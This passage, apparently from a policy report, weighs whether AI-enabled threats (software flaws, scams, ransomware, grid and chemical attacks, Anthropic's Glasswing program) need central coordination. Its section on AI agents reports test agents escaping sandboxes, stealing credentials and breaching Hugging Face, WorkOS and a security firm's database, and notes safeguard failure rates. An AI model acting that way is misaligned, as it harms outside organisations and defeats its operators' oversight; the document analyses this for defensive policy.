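Suppose analysts can process 40,000 flaws a year and 60,000 arrive. After two years, 40,000 are waiting, and a new one has to wait a year. A similar backlog formed at NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity to CVE entries. NIST slowed its work in early 2024, and many thousands of entries piled up. An open-weight model can now turn a fix into an exploit within a day, so analysts have to start with the flaws that attackers already use or could use against the most computers, rather than take them in order of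 arrival.

Disclosure is under strain too, and not only from Anthropic's reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for vulnerability reports in early 2026 because so many were worthless and written with AI. A common way to test reports before sending them would save maintainers more time than faster numbering. The customary 90-day disclosure deadline also looks too long when an attacker with a similar model might find the same flaw a week later, but a shorter one would hurt maintainers who are already behind.

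### Sharing warnings about attacks

A company that detects an intruder can help others by describing the attack, for example by listing the internet addresses the intruder used. Since the late 1990s many American industries have had information sharing and analysis centers, which collect such reports and send warnings to members. Banks pay for theirs through dues.

The value of a warning depends on how fast it travels. Suppose a gang attacks 30 hospitals from the same server, one a day, and succeeds one time in five. On average, it will break into six. If a warning lets the remaining hospitals block the server after three days, the average falls to 0.6. But if AI agents attack all 30 hospitals within an hour, a warning that takes three days helps none of them. Computers would then have to send and apply warnings automatically, and a false report could make every hospital block a harmless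 service at once.

Sharing also carries legal risks. A report might reveal customers' data, and competitors who exchange information might face antitrust complaints. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack for defensive purposes, provided they remove personal information they know is irrelevant. The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November, at first only until January 30, 2026.

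Companies could still share while the law was suspended, but their lawyers had more reason to advise against it. The law costs the government almost nothing and restricts nobody, so it is probably the cheapest form of central help in any of these cases. Making it permanent would remove the uncertainty. An industry group could not replace it with a contract, because a contract among members does not bind customers or prosecutors.

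Federal cuts did more harm to the weakest members. The sharing center for state and local governments had used federal support to offer many services for free. That support ended on September 30, 2025, and the center began charging for membership. A large state can pay, but a small town below the security poverty line may leave. It would then stop receiving warnings and stop reporting the attacks it sees, so the remaining members would learn of fewer attacks.

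### Watching for outbreaks

Infected people shed many kinds of virus into sewage, sometimes before they feel ill and whether or not they see a doctor, so one sample from a treatment plant can cover a whole city. Plants take the samples and laboratories test them, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets common methods and combines the results. Without common methods, a rise in one city might only reflect a change in its laboratory's test.

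Most tests detect only particular viruses and would miss a new one. Genomic surveillance reads the genetic code of samples, so it can detect new variants. If laboratories read everything in a sample, they could perhaps also detect an unknown engineered virus, but this is more expensive because a virus makes up only a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage.

The results are most useful when laboratories pool them. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus, and laboratories elsewhere began designing tests and vaccines within days, before most countries had detected a case. A shared database lets one country's sample protect people everywhere, so each country has a reason to let others pay for sampling.

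That makes monitoring easy to neglect. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the CDC's wastewater program from about $125 million a year to $25 million. If such a program ended, rich cities could keep testing on their own, but an outbreak might start somewhere that had stopped. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues say in *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) that the Covid pandemic exposed failures in monitoring, and they want systems built for continuous readiness. Britain published a new approach to biological surveillance in July, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

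Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the results. A local health department can close a school or warn hospitals without asking a national authority, but it needs to trust the data and have staff who can interpret it.

### A standard for indoor air

Air filters need much less central coordination. In 2023, ASHRAE, a professional society of ventilation engineers, published a standard that sets how much clean air each person should get when the risk of airborne infection is high. A classroom needs 20 liters per second for each person, and the air can come from outdoors or from a filter.

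With 30 people, the room needs 600 liters of clean air per second. If its ventilation already supplies 200, filters must add 400, or 1,440 cubic meters an hour. A school could meet this with four portable filters that each clean 400 cubic meters an hour. The standard lets schools work this out without hiring an expert and compare products from different makers.

ASHRAE can't make anyone comply with its standard, but a city or state can write it into the building code, and then owners have to pay to meet it. Trials in care homes have so far found only small and uncertain benefits from air cleaning, so requiring it everywhere would be premature. If ASHRAE closed, the filters would keep working and engineers could still use the published figures.

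### Who could run the center instead of the state

ASHRAE and the banks' sharing center show that a central service doesn't have to belong to a government. Industry consortia work best where members benefit from each other's precautions and can afford to join, but they have little influence over companies that don't join. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the head of a DNA supplier calls the voluntary system insufficient and asks for national standards with real consequences for those who ignore them. Established suppliers gain from rules that burden cheaper rivals, so they have a commercial interest in supporting them. But free screening software keeps the burden on small suppliers fairly low.

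An open protocol is a set of rules that anyone can follow without permission, like the rules for email. Luxembourg's numbering scheme and free DNA screening software both take this approach. An open protocol doesn't shut down just because one office runs out of money. But someone still has to maintain it, settle disagreements and update it when attackers adapt. A protocol by itself also gives suppliers no reason to use it.

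Insurers can supply that reason. Many require backups and a second proof of identity before covering cyberattacks, and they can charge careless clients more. American fire insurers did something similar in the 1890s when they supported a laboratory to test electrical equipment. But insurers rely on most clients not making claims at the same time, so a flaw that hits everyone at once could ruin them. That is why the insurance market Lloyd's of London told its members to exclude the worst state-backed cyberattacks from coverage. Insurers also have little influence over a terrorist's DNA supplier or a clinic that can't afford insurance.

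The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which several decision-makers act independently at different scales but take account of one another. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared American police forces and found that large departments did no better than small ones at patrolling similar neighborhoods, and often did worse. But crime laboratories and training worked better at a larger scale. The best size depended on the task, so a region could have many small patrol forces and one laboratory.

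In her later work on fisheries, forests and irrigation, she found that users often managed a shared resource well without a state owner or private property. Successful groups usually knew who their members were, checked whether they kept the rules, and punished a first offense lightly. Software makers and banks resemble such groups, since they deal with one another for years and value their reputations. DNA suppliers fit less well, because the others may not know of a careless seller. A light punishment would also come too late if the first offense led to a pandemic.

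In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience needs polycentric governance. They doubt whether the US government can support it, because of decades of added veto points and procedures. They prefer repairing the ordinary process of government, which would help with other problems too, but they don't show that this can be done before the next dangerous capability spreads.

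The four cases support their doubts. Within two years, the United States nearly let the CVE contract expire, let the law on threat sharing lapse, stopped paying for local governments' warning center and missed its own deadline for DNA rules by 15 months. In each case, officials or legislators only had to renew or replace something that already existed, which posed no hard technical problem.

This record is also a reason to doubt central control, since the same government would have to run it. Restricting a few laboratories takes fewer agencies, but deciding correctly which models to restrict also takes skill. A service has an advantage over central control because others can prepare a substitute, as they did for the CVE catalog. Banks can pay for warnings through dues, and a second catalog can number software flaws. Neither dues nor a second catalog will make an unwilling DNA supplier screen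 its orders or pay for sewage tests in a poor city, so those tasks depend most on a competent government.

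## Do access restrictions and hardening replace or strengthen each other?

A government with limited money and attention may have to choose between restricting dangerous AI models and helping people defend themselves. The right choice depends partly on how each policy changes the value of the other. The policies are substitutes if having more of one makes the other less valuable, and complements if it makes the other more valuable.

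### When each lowers the value of the other

Suppose that criminals attempt a certain attack 100 times a year, and that each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success. On average, they would succeed once a decade. Restrictions that make the capability scarcer might cut the number of attempts tenfold, and hardening might cut the chance of success tenfold.

| Expected successes a year | No restrictions (100 attempts) | Restrictions (10 attempts) |
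|---|---|---|
| No hardening (0.1% chance) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Hardening (0.01% chance) | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Access restrictions and hardening are substitutes at the margin, because hardening prevents 0.09 successful attacks a year without restrictions but only a tenth as many (0.009) with them.

Either policy alone may still not be enough. If people will tolerate only 0.002 successes a year, or one in 500 years, they need both policies unless hardening cuts the chance of success fiftyfold instead of tenfold. That is possible in principle, but defenders usually make the cheapest improvements first, so the extra fivefold cut may cost more than the first tenfold one. Combining the two policies will often be cheaper.

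The two policies can also strengthen each other if the initial risk is high. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 1 percent chance of success, and a single success would be catastrophic. With neither policy, a catastrophe within the year is almost certain. Restrictions that cut the number of attempts tenfold lower its probability to about 63 percent, as does hardening that cuts each attempt's chance of success tenfold. Both together lower it to about 10 percent. Hardening therefore reduces the risk by 37 percentage points without restrictions and by 54 with them. Either policy alone prevents most of the successful attacks, but at least one attack would probably still succeed.

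### What a delay makes possible

This model leaves out time. Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet. She wants governments and companies to use this time for large defensive projects, many of which need no AI. Her examples include teaching power and water companies what attacks to expect, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine.

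She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new frontier models private for a while, which postpones the buffer's end. Researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, which lets preparation start earlier. For example, AI companies run trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

A simple deployment curve shows what the extra time is worth. Suppose that after a warning, defenders need two months to organize and then protect 10 percent of targets each month. If attackers get the capability D months after the warning, the share of targets already protected is

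(D − 2) × 10 percent, for D between 2 and 12.

If attackers get the capability after two months, no target is ready, and the average target stays exposed for five months. If they get it after seven months, half the targets are ready and the average exposure falls to 1.25 months. After 12 months, every target is ready. Warning defenders five months earlier helps as much as delaying attackers five months longer.

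Without hardening, even a 12-month delay from access restrictions would leave every target exposed when it ended. Hardening without a delay would leave most targets exposed for months. Only the combination avoids exposure altogether, so access restrictions and hardening are complements when even one successful attack is unacceptable. For ordinary cybercrime, they are partly substitutes because hardening reduces the benefit of a delay. A five-month delay prevents five months of exposure per target if nobody is hardening, but only 3.75 months on average if defenders already are.

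The curve assumes that defenders know what to fix. In software, they may need the new model itself to find the flaws, in which case they can't start without early access to it.

Toner accepts that her strategy may fail. She is pessimistic about a world in which AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once. A buffer could also end suddenly if someone discovered a technique that made models people had already downloaded much better at hacking.

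### Who had Mythos Preview and what they repaired

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic offered the defenders it selected in April 2026 up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. In June it added roughly 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

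Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. The total comes from a survey of some of the partners, and fewer than half of those said how many flaws they had patched, so outsiders can't tell what share the partners repaired.

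Open-source software is easier to track because Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws it reports to maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
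| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched 532 flaws in a little over five months, or about 100 a month. At that pace, the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. This probably exaggerates the backlog, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review and some of them describe no real flaw. But GLM-5.3, a comparable open-weight model, came out only about four months after Glasswing began, so the buffer ended well before many open-source projects had finished their repairs.

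Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Users of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to users not having to wait for volunteers.

In August Anthropic added a fund of $35 million in credits to help open-source maintainers patch flaws, automate that work and make their projects resistant to whole classes of attack (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Resistance to whole classes of attack could do the most good in the long run, because maintainers who have ruled out a class of flaw don't need a head start when a new model gets better at finding such flaws. But the credits pay for the use of Claude, so they mainly help projects that already have people to run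 it, as TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out.

### What outsiders criticized

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a much harsher account in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counting only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers have released fixes for 629 of the reported flaws.

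The 37,966 findings are all the flaws Claude suspected, and maintainers had received reports of only about one in seven. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 and judged 94 percent real. However, that percentage includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws maintainers don't plan to fix, and it may not hold for the unreviewed findings.

VulnCheck's complaint about maintainers' workload is more convincing. In October Anthropic began letting projects request a scan and sort through the results themselves. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could track, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine still awaited a decision.

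Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it receives so many. That saves its maintainers time, but attackers can now read about these flaws before they are fixed. Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 flaws it reported. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the result suggests that careful checking is worth the delay.

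In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complains that Anthropic asks people to trust it without releasing details. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Anthropic does publish a digital fingerprint of each finding in its ledger, so that people can check later that it didn't change the details. But the number of flaws the partners have fixed doesn't need to be secret, and it is the most important missing number.

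### Other ways to give defenders a head start

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a program that vets its users, as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber does. The program has three levels of access. Hospitals, utilities, open-source maintainers and individual researchers can apply for the most basic level, where Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts in a test of multi-stage attacks. The next level is for organizations that test defenses by attacking them. At that level the safeguards blocked none of the attempts, and the model completed 34 of 50, as many as it did without safeguards. Anthropic therefore relies on vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse there.

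Wider access helps more defenders but also gives criminals more accounts to steal. If each approved organization has an independent 0.1 percent chance (an invented number) of losing control of its account each year, the chance that at least one does is 18 percent with 200 organizations and 86 percent with 2,000. A provider can shut down a stolen account, so account theft is much less serious than theft of the model's weights.

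Anthropic's code-scanning service limits the danger further. Since August, customers have been able to scan code with Mythos 5 and get a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they can't ask the model to write an exploit. A thief with such an account might still scan open-source code that other people use and find its flaws.

In Toner's terms, Zuckerberg's plan to share unfinished models with the government would start preparation earlier instead of postponing the spread. He would still release the finished models publicly immediately, because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign rivals get ahead.

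Zuckerberg's plan might not give defenders much time. An unfinished model may not yet have the dangerous skill, and if it acquired that skill two months before release, the defenders in the deployment curve would only just have organized by the release. The government also doesn't maintain most of the software at risk, so it would have to report the flaws to the companies and volunteers who do. In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg leaves some room for a delay. He accepts that the government may need "potentially some period of advantage" with advanced systems, and that laboratories with a lead of more than a few months might take longer to reduce new risks.

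### How each policy can undermine the other

Restrictions can shut out people who need the restricted tool. By June, about 200 organizations had been offered Mythos Preview, but Anthropic wrote that month that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. The Hugging Face break-in showed that filters on public models can also keep a defender from getting help.

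Partners also faced limits on sharing what they found, until Anthropic changed its policy in May. Quartz (2026) reports that the change followed pressure from lawmakers and others who thought the limits put smaller organizations at a disadvantage. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should prevent an organization from warning others about urgent risks. Limits on sharing make leaks to attackers less likely, but a small company can't protect itself against a flaw that only its larger competitors know about.

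A successful restriction can make defenders complacent. According to TNW, attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in earlier years, although the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45 percent. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic by November. A hospital director might conclude from these numbers that patches can wait, but attacks may have stayed rare partly because few attackers had a model like GLM-5.3, which nobody could download until the second half of the year. Defenders may also have fixed the most useful flaws in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in, such as stolen passwords.

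Faith in defenses can in turn weaken support for restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues compare AI policy to climate policy, in which governments try both to cut emissions and to adapt to warming. Some climate campaigners used to worry that discussing adaptation would make people less willing to cut emissions. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation, so governments can at least pay for both.

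This could happen with AI. Zuckerberg, for example, argues against withholding capabilities now partly because he expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure." Even if he is right about the long run, hospitals depend on today's code in the meantime.

Governments could reduce both problems by tying the end of a restriction to progress on repairs. For example, a developer might keep a model restricted until the makers of the most widely used software had fixed 90 percent of the serious flaws the model found, or until six months had passed, whichever came first. Without the time limit, one slow software maker could delay access for everyone else, and an open-weight rival would probably appear in the meantime.

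### Have defenders used past delays well?

Large software companies seem to have used the Glasswing delay fairly well. Mozilla repaired Firefox for its users, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Companies usually publish a vulnerability together with its fix, so this suggests they fixed many flaws, though it doesn't show how many users installed the fixes.

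Some of that work may have come from organizations without access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Glasswing prompted many of them to scan their own code with public models. If so, announcing the model while withholding it did more for hardening than a secret delay would have.

An older case had a similar result. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system computers use to look up internet addresses by name. Software makers worked on fixes in secret for months and released them together on July 8. Kaminsky wanted to give network operators another 30 days before the details came out, but the details leaked after about two weeks. The secrecy lasted long enough for a few companies to write the fixes, but not long enough for many operators to install them.

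Governments have made poorer use of the time they had to prepare in biology. In 2025 Toner thought AI was already close enough to helping novices make known pathogens that preparations should begin, including more screening of DNA orders. But American officials were 15 months late in issuing new screening rules. Software companies had a stronger reason to hurry, because the flaws were in products they sell.

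## Which threats could be handled without central coordination?

Software companies repaired their own products quickly because they gained directly from the repairs. That kind of incentive is one of five features that help decide whether people can handle a threat without a center:

1. Bounded harm: one successful attack causes a limited loss that society can absorb.
2. Private benefit: whoever pays for the defense gets most of the benefit. Hidden car trackers mostly benefited other drivers, so too few people bought them.
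3. Time: the likely targets can put a defense in place before many attackers have the capability.
4. Recovery: victims notice the attack soon enough to limit the damage, and can then recover.
5. Independence: if one party neglects its defenses, the others stay safe.

A threat that passes all five tests does not require central coordination. If the harm is bounded but the threat fails another test, shared services such as warnings, subsidies and standards can often be enough. Restrictions on access are also necessary if a single successful attack would be intolerable, or if the likely targets have no practical way to protect themselves. These restrictions may apply to a material rather than an AI model.

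### Fake payment requests

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or a boss to persuade an employee to send money to the wrong account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 24,768 complaints of this crime and $3.05 billion in losses, about $123,000 per complaint.

AI makes the disguise more convincing. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the finance chief and other colleagues. But PPC Land reports that victims linked only about $30 million of the 2025 losses from business email compromise to AI. The true figure is probably higher, since victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI to write an email. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on AI-assisted fraud are scarce.

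A call-back rule works however good the imitation is. Before paying into a new account, an employee phones the supplier or colleague on a number the company already had. If a company makes 200 such calls a year, each taking ten minutes of a $60-an-hour employee's time, the rule costs $2,000 a year. It pays for itself if it prevents one average loss every 60 years. Nobody knows exactly how much fraud these rules stop, because companies rarely report failed attempts. In one reported attempt in 2024, a caller imitating the voice of Ferrari's chief executive hung up when another executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended.

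Passkeys make it harder for criminals to take over an employee's mailbox, but they don't stop employees from believing fake requests. A passkey is a cryptographic key on a phone or computer that works only with the real website, so its owner can't type it into a fake one. In a 2019 study, Google found that codes sent by text message stopped 96 percent of mass phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted ones, while physical security keys, which rely on the same principle as passkeys, stopped all of them.

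Companies can therefore prevent most of this fraud alone, but recovering stolen money can require the FBI's help. In August 2025, home buyers' lawyers tried unsuccessfully to reach the bank that had received a fraudulent transfer of more than $449,000. The FBI then asked the bank to freeze the money, and the full amount was still there. In 2025, the FBI's freezing service handled attempted thefts worth $1.16 billion and froze 58 percent of the money.

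Organizations that verify payment requests by phone can do without central coordination in most cases. The best argument against relying on them to protect themselves is a case from Oregon, where a city government sent criminals more than $6 million. The receiving bank already knew the account was suspect because a home buyer in Missouri had reported it a month earlier, so it contacted the city's bank, which recalled the money. No city could have learned about that account on its own, but a phone call before the payment would probably have been enough to prevent the fraud.

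### Investment and romance scams

Investment scams cost Americans much more, about $8.6 billion in reported losses in 2025. Criminals befriend someone online, show them false profits and encourage them to invest more. PPC Land reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in losses that victims linked to AI.

These scams fail the recovery test badly. The FBI warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78 percent of them did not know they were being cheated. Many other victims never report their losses. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that the true cost of all online scams and crimes was more than seven times the losses people reported to the FBI.

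People can protect themselves somewhat by asking a relative before they invest, but criminals often persuade them to keep the investment secret. Banks can do more because they see the payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. They must also repay most victims tricked into sending money, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to prevent fraud. Losses to such scams in Britain fell by only 2 percent in 2024, but the rules applied for less than three months of that year.

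Shared services seem necessary for stopping scams, even if banks and phone makers could sell good protection on their own, perhaps as an AI assistant that warns the user. Such an assistant would help people who listen to it. But a bank can't see that an account elsewhere has already received money from other victims, and no customer can raid a scam compound in Southeast Asia.

### Ransomware

The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, 28 percent more than in 2023. It recorded only $32 million in losses, but that figure usually leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no amount.

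Ransomware victims have become much less willing to pay. Coveware, which negotiates with the gangs, found that 85 percent of its clients paid in early 2019 and about a quarter in late 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total payments fell by 35 percent in 2024, to about $814 million. Likely reasons include better backups, police operations against the largest gangs, and victims learning that gangs don't always keep their promises.

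A company can follow most of the FBI's recommendations on its own, including keeping offline backups that nobody can alter, requiring a second proof of identity and dividing its network into compartments. These measures matter more as attacks get faster. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* relays an account by David Kennedy, a former National Security Agency hacker, who said AI agents stole a customer's data and encrypted its files within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later. Nobody has confirmed his account, but if attacks become that fast, barriers and backups will protect a company better than staff who have to notice and respond.

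Restoring data from backups can take a long time. A company that has 500 servers and can restore 25 a day needs 20 days to recover. Backups also can't stop a gang from publishing what it stole. In February 2024 intruders entered Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity. The company paid a $22 million ransom, but for weeks pharmacies and hospitals across the country had trouble getting paid. The theft also exposed the data of about 190 million people, who could not have improved the company's security themselves.

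Ransomware calls for shared services, even though companies' own precautions may explain much of the fall in ransom payments. A well-run furniture maker may manage without central coordination, but a hospital that depends on a supplier like Change Healthcare is less able to, and even the furniture maker benefits when police break up a gang. The case for restricting AI models is weaker than the case for shared services because most victims recover.

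### Chemical attacks

As with anthrax, the amount of poison gas released limits the harm. Aum Shinrikyo spent years and millions of dollars on a sarin plant that never worked as intended. Only about 3 percent of the chemical plots in the database that Gupta and colleagues used caused at least 100 casualties. If AI led to 100 more plots and changed nothing else, there would be about three more attacks of that size.

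AI helps with knowledge much more than with materials. In 2022, researchers at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a drug-design model had generated 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known nerve agents, in under six hours. The researchers did not synthesize any of them. An attacker with the list would still need ingredients, equipment and the skill to make the chemicals without being poisoned.

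People can do little in advance to protect themselves from a gas attack, since commuters don't carry gas masks every day. A subway operator can install detectors and rehearse evacuations, and hospitals can stock antidotes and practice washing contaminated patients. These steps save lives, but mostly after people have breathed the gas.

Chemical attacks therefore fail the time test even though their harm is bounded, and protection depends largely on controlling materials. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain chemicals and admit inspectors. Sellers can report strange orders only if someone is responsible for receiving the reports. An American program required high-risk chemical plants to improve their security and check workers against a list of suspected terrorists, but it lapsed in July 2023 because Congress did not renew it.

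Sabotage of a chemical plant is the hardest threat to prevent by controlling sales, because the saboteur would not need to buy or make anything. In 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The harm from sabotaging such a plant would have a limit, though a very high one. The plant's owner can lower that limit by keeping less of the poison on site, but the neighbors get most of the benefit, so regulators probably have to require it.

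### Power grids

When a power line fails, its load shifts immediately to other lines. Suppose three lines share a load of 180 megawatts and each can carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each and the power stays on. If two fail, the third has to carry all 180, so it shuts down too. Operators usually plan for the loss of any single large component, but an attacker can disable several at once. In August 2003, a few lines in Ohio touched trees while a software fault kept alarms from sounding in the control room. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

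Manual controls can limit the damage from an attack on a power company's computers. In December 2015 hackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. A utility that has replaced its field crews with remote controls might take much longer.

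States have carried out the best-known attacks on power grids so far. Lohn writes that cyberterrorists have historically had relatively little technical ability, which AI could change. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* describes one person who attacked nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks with Claude's help. At a water utility, the attacker got into the office network and then tried to reach the systems that run the equipment. According to the security company Dragos, Claude on its own identified those systems as important.

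Communities can prepare for a power outage even if they can't stop the attack that causes it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. A neighborhood can also build a microgrid, a small network with its own generators that can disconnect from the main grid and keep running. Most rooftop solar panels shut off in a blackout unless the owner has a battery and suitable equipment.

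Local generators also give attackers more places to enter. In December 2025 hackers broke into more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms kept producing electricity, but their operators lost contact with some of the equipment. Each farm is too small to bring down a national grid, though many farms that use the same badly secured device could fail together.

A national grid still needs a central operator to match supply to demand from second to second and decide the order in which power stations restart. Shared services seem sufficient for outages that last hours or days. An attack that physically destroyed many large transformers would be far worse, since replacements can take years to arrive. If AI enabled small groups to do this, there would be a good case for restricting the most capable hacking models until utilities had safeguards that no software could override.

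### AI agents that break into outside systems

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped test agent provides some of the clearest evidence of what a target can do alone. Hugging Face explains that the agent entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several groups of computers over a weekend. The company closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials without knowing whose agent it was. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI realized its own models were behind the break-in only after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so.

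Other organizations' weak security helped the agent. OpenAI found that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services, relaying traffic through one and storing data in another. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the cloud company Modal Labs had a compromised account too.

Only the organization that runs an agent can keep it from getting out. That organization can also find victims who may not have noticed the attack. Anthropic searched its records and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In one, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database. The earliest case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. It then searched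 about 481 million records of its models' work for others and found no cases as severe.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as planned. But many useful agents need the internet. Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* that agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs in a UK AI Security Institute study. Filters can help with connected agents. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely.

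Developers are not always careful enough to be relied on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. In other cases, no developer may be in a position to help. In October 2026 an independent researcher's agent escaped its test environment and took customer records from the software company WorkOS. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the agent first got in on October 25. WorkOS noticed five days later, when the agent began taking records in bulk, and cut off public access to the tool involved. The company learned where the agent came from after the researcher came forward.

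*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But the bill's reporting rules exclude incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. A shutdown order also could not stop copies of an open-weight model on private computers.

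Targets need strong defenses no matter who runs the agent, and a shared channel for tracing agents and warning other victims would help them. Operators should also have to contain their agents. Liability could enforce that without requiring a license for every model, so shared services may be enough. This conclusion is quite uncertain because all these agents were pursuing narrow tasks. An agent that tried to hide or copy itself would be harder for its targets to stop.

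### Nine threats compared

The table adds three threats from earlier sections. Mass exploitation of software flaws mostly causes losses that people can repair, but shared code and slow patching expose others. Giving defenders a head start reduces the damage but is not essential. Controlling explosives protects more people from a lone drone attacker than interceptors do. An engineered pandemic fails all five tests.

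"Yes" means the threat passes the test. High confidence means new evidence is unlikely to change the verdict, and low confidence means one well-documented attack could change it.

| Threat | Bounded harm | Private benefit | Time | Recovery | Independence | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake payment requests to organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No center needed | Medium |
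| Investment and romance scams | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Mostly | Shared services needed | High |
| Ransomware | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | No | Shared services needed | Medium |
| Mass software exploitation | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Shared services needed | Medium |
| Power grid attacks | Hours or days: yes; months: no | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Shared services needed | Low |
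| Unauthorized AI agents | So far | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Shared services needed | Low |
| Chemical attacks | Yes, but the limit can be high | No | No | Partly | Partly | Restrictions on access also needed, mainly to materials | High for materials, low for AI models |
| AI-guided drones, lone attacker | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly | Restrictions on access also needed, mainly to explosives | Medium |
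| Engineered pandemics | No | No | No | No | No | Restrictions on access also needed, to materials and at least temporarily to AI models | High for materials, medium for AI models |
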